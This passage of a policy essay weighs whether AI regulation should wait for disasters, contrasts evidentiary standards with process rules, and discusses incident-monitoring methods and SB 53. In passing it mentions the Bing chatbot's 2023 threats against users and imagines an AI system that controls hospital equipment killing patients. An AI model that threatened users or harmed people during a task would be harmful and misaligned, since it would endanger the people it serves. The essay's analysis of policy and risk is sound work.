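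Some safety campaigners add that AI differs from most dangers because the first large accident could kill everyone, leaving no politicians to respond. They think it is reckless to wait for a smaller accident and grim to hope for one. The argument should persuade anyone who accepts its premise, but most of the disagreement is about that premise. Events in 2026 gave the campaigners better evidence. The Mythos announcement and the breach of Hugging Face both prompted officials to act even though nobody had died, but neither had produced a binding federal law by early December.

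Near misses can lead people to conclude that the danger was exaggerated. Many treated the Bing chatbot's threats in 2023 as a fault that Microsoft had quickly fixed. Even deaths might not convince people that the danger is real. If an AI system that controlled hospital equipment killed patients in several cities, the first reports might blame a power cut or a bad software update. By the time investigators found the true cause, many people would have made up their minds.

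People's prior beliefs therefore affect whether they see an event as a warning. Those who expect a crisis and those who refuse to wait for one can agree on much of the preparation, such as explaining the risks, drafting rules and building institutions that can investigate. They disagree about how much political effort to spend on strong rules now. Anton Leicht warns that advocates lose credibility when predicted disasters do not arrive, which is a reason to save some of that effort for later.

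### How much evidence should come first

In a 2024 article, seventeen researchers, including Li and Rishi Bommasani, argued that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that this standard can be self-defeating. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish, so officials who wait for proof before requiring disclosure may never see it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no data on a kind of disaster that has never happened.

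Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer goes about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers argue that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen process measures, including registering models, assessing risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government safety institute.

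Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that the requirements would be burdensome, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence.

The second answer is better than the first. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, but it matters for a small company without lawyers, which is why many of these laws exempt smaller developers. Some of their fifteen measures also go beyond paperwork. One would let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', which could change what the company has to do as much as a direct order would.

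The two sides moved closer in California. Five of the seventeen researchers, including Li and Bommasani, worked on the state's report, which recommended rules that would generate evidence. Both groups would accept early disclosure and ask for more proof before a ban. They mainly disagree about measures in between, such as compulsory audits or a power to delay a release, which cost more than disclosure but can prevent harm instead of only describing it.

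The history of tobacco regulation shows why disclosure may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues recount how American cigarette companies publicly emphasised doubt about the dangers of smoking, even though their own research had confirmed them. The companies lobbied for a one-line packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", while a proposal in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones. Weaker federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. The California report concludes that outsiders must be able to check what companies disclose. SB 53 follows only part of that advice, because it does not require an outside audit.

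### Tracking trends instead of single incidents

Counting ordinary AI failures is another way to depend less on dramatic events. But the number of reported failures can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it or because journalists have become more interested. If people used AI agents ten times as much and incidents rose fivefold, there would be many more bad headlines even though the danger per use had halved.

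In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose treating AI incident reports the way health agencies treat incomplete case counts in an epidemic. They would adjust the counts for reporting delays, media attention and how widely people use a system. A panel of experts would then place each type of harm in one of six phases, ranging from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. Each phase would suggest a different response. A harm with a few scattered cases might need only monitoring, while a rapidly growing one might justify compulsory reports and audits.

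They tested the idea on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision and the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news stories, recorded up to four incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The researchers classified each month separately from the two sources. The results agreed 15.3 percent of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. A standard measure of agreement, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, gives:

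(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

News reports were almost useless for telling which phase the technology was in. The number of incidents in the news stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though that decline could easily have been due to chance. The researchers also argue that an informed person could have identified the important changes from the news reports alone. They had already analysed the official figures, however, so their demonstration was not a blind test.

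No official count of deepfakes exists, so the researchers estimated use by counting how many programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on a software-sharing site. This is a poor guide to how many fakes people made. On this measure, reported harm rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. They think harm stayed high because nobody can recall software that thousands of people have copied, whereas a regulator can ground a company's cars.

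Compulsory reporting would improve these estimates, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a start. But the states' narrow definitions will produce few reports, and a count of incidents is hard to interpret without figures on use. A better rule would also require companies to report, in confidence, how many hours their agents worked and how often a person supervised them. Such data would keep attention on common harms that never become national news, as ordinary gun homicides seldom do.

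Trends are much less informative about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. Nine safe flights are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. For such dangers, officials have to rely more on tests, inspections and reports of near misses than on past accident counts.
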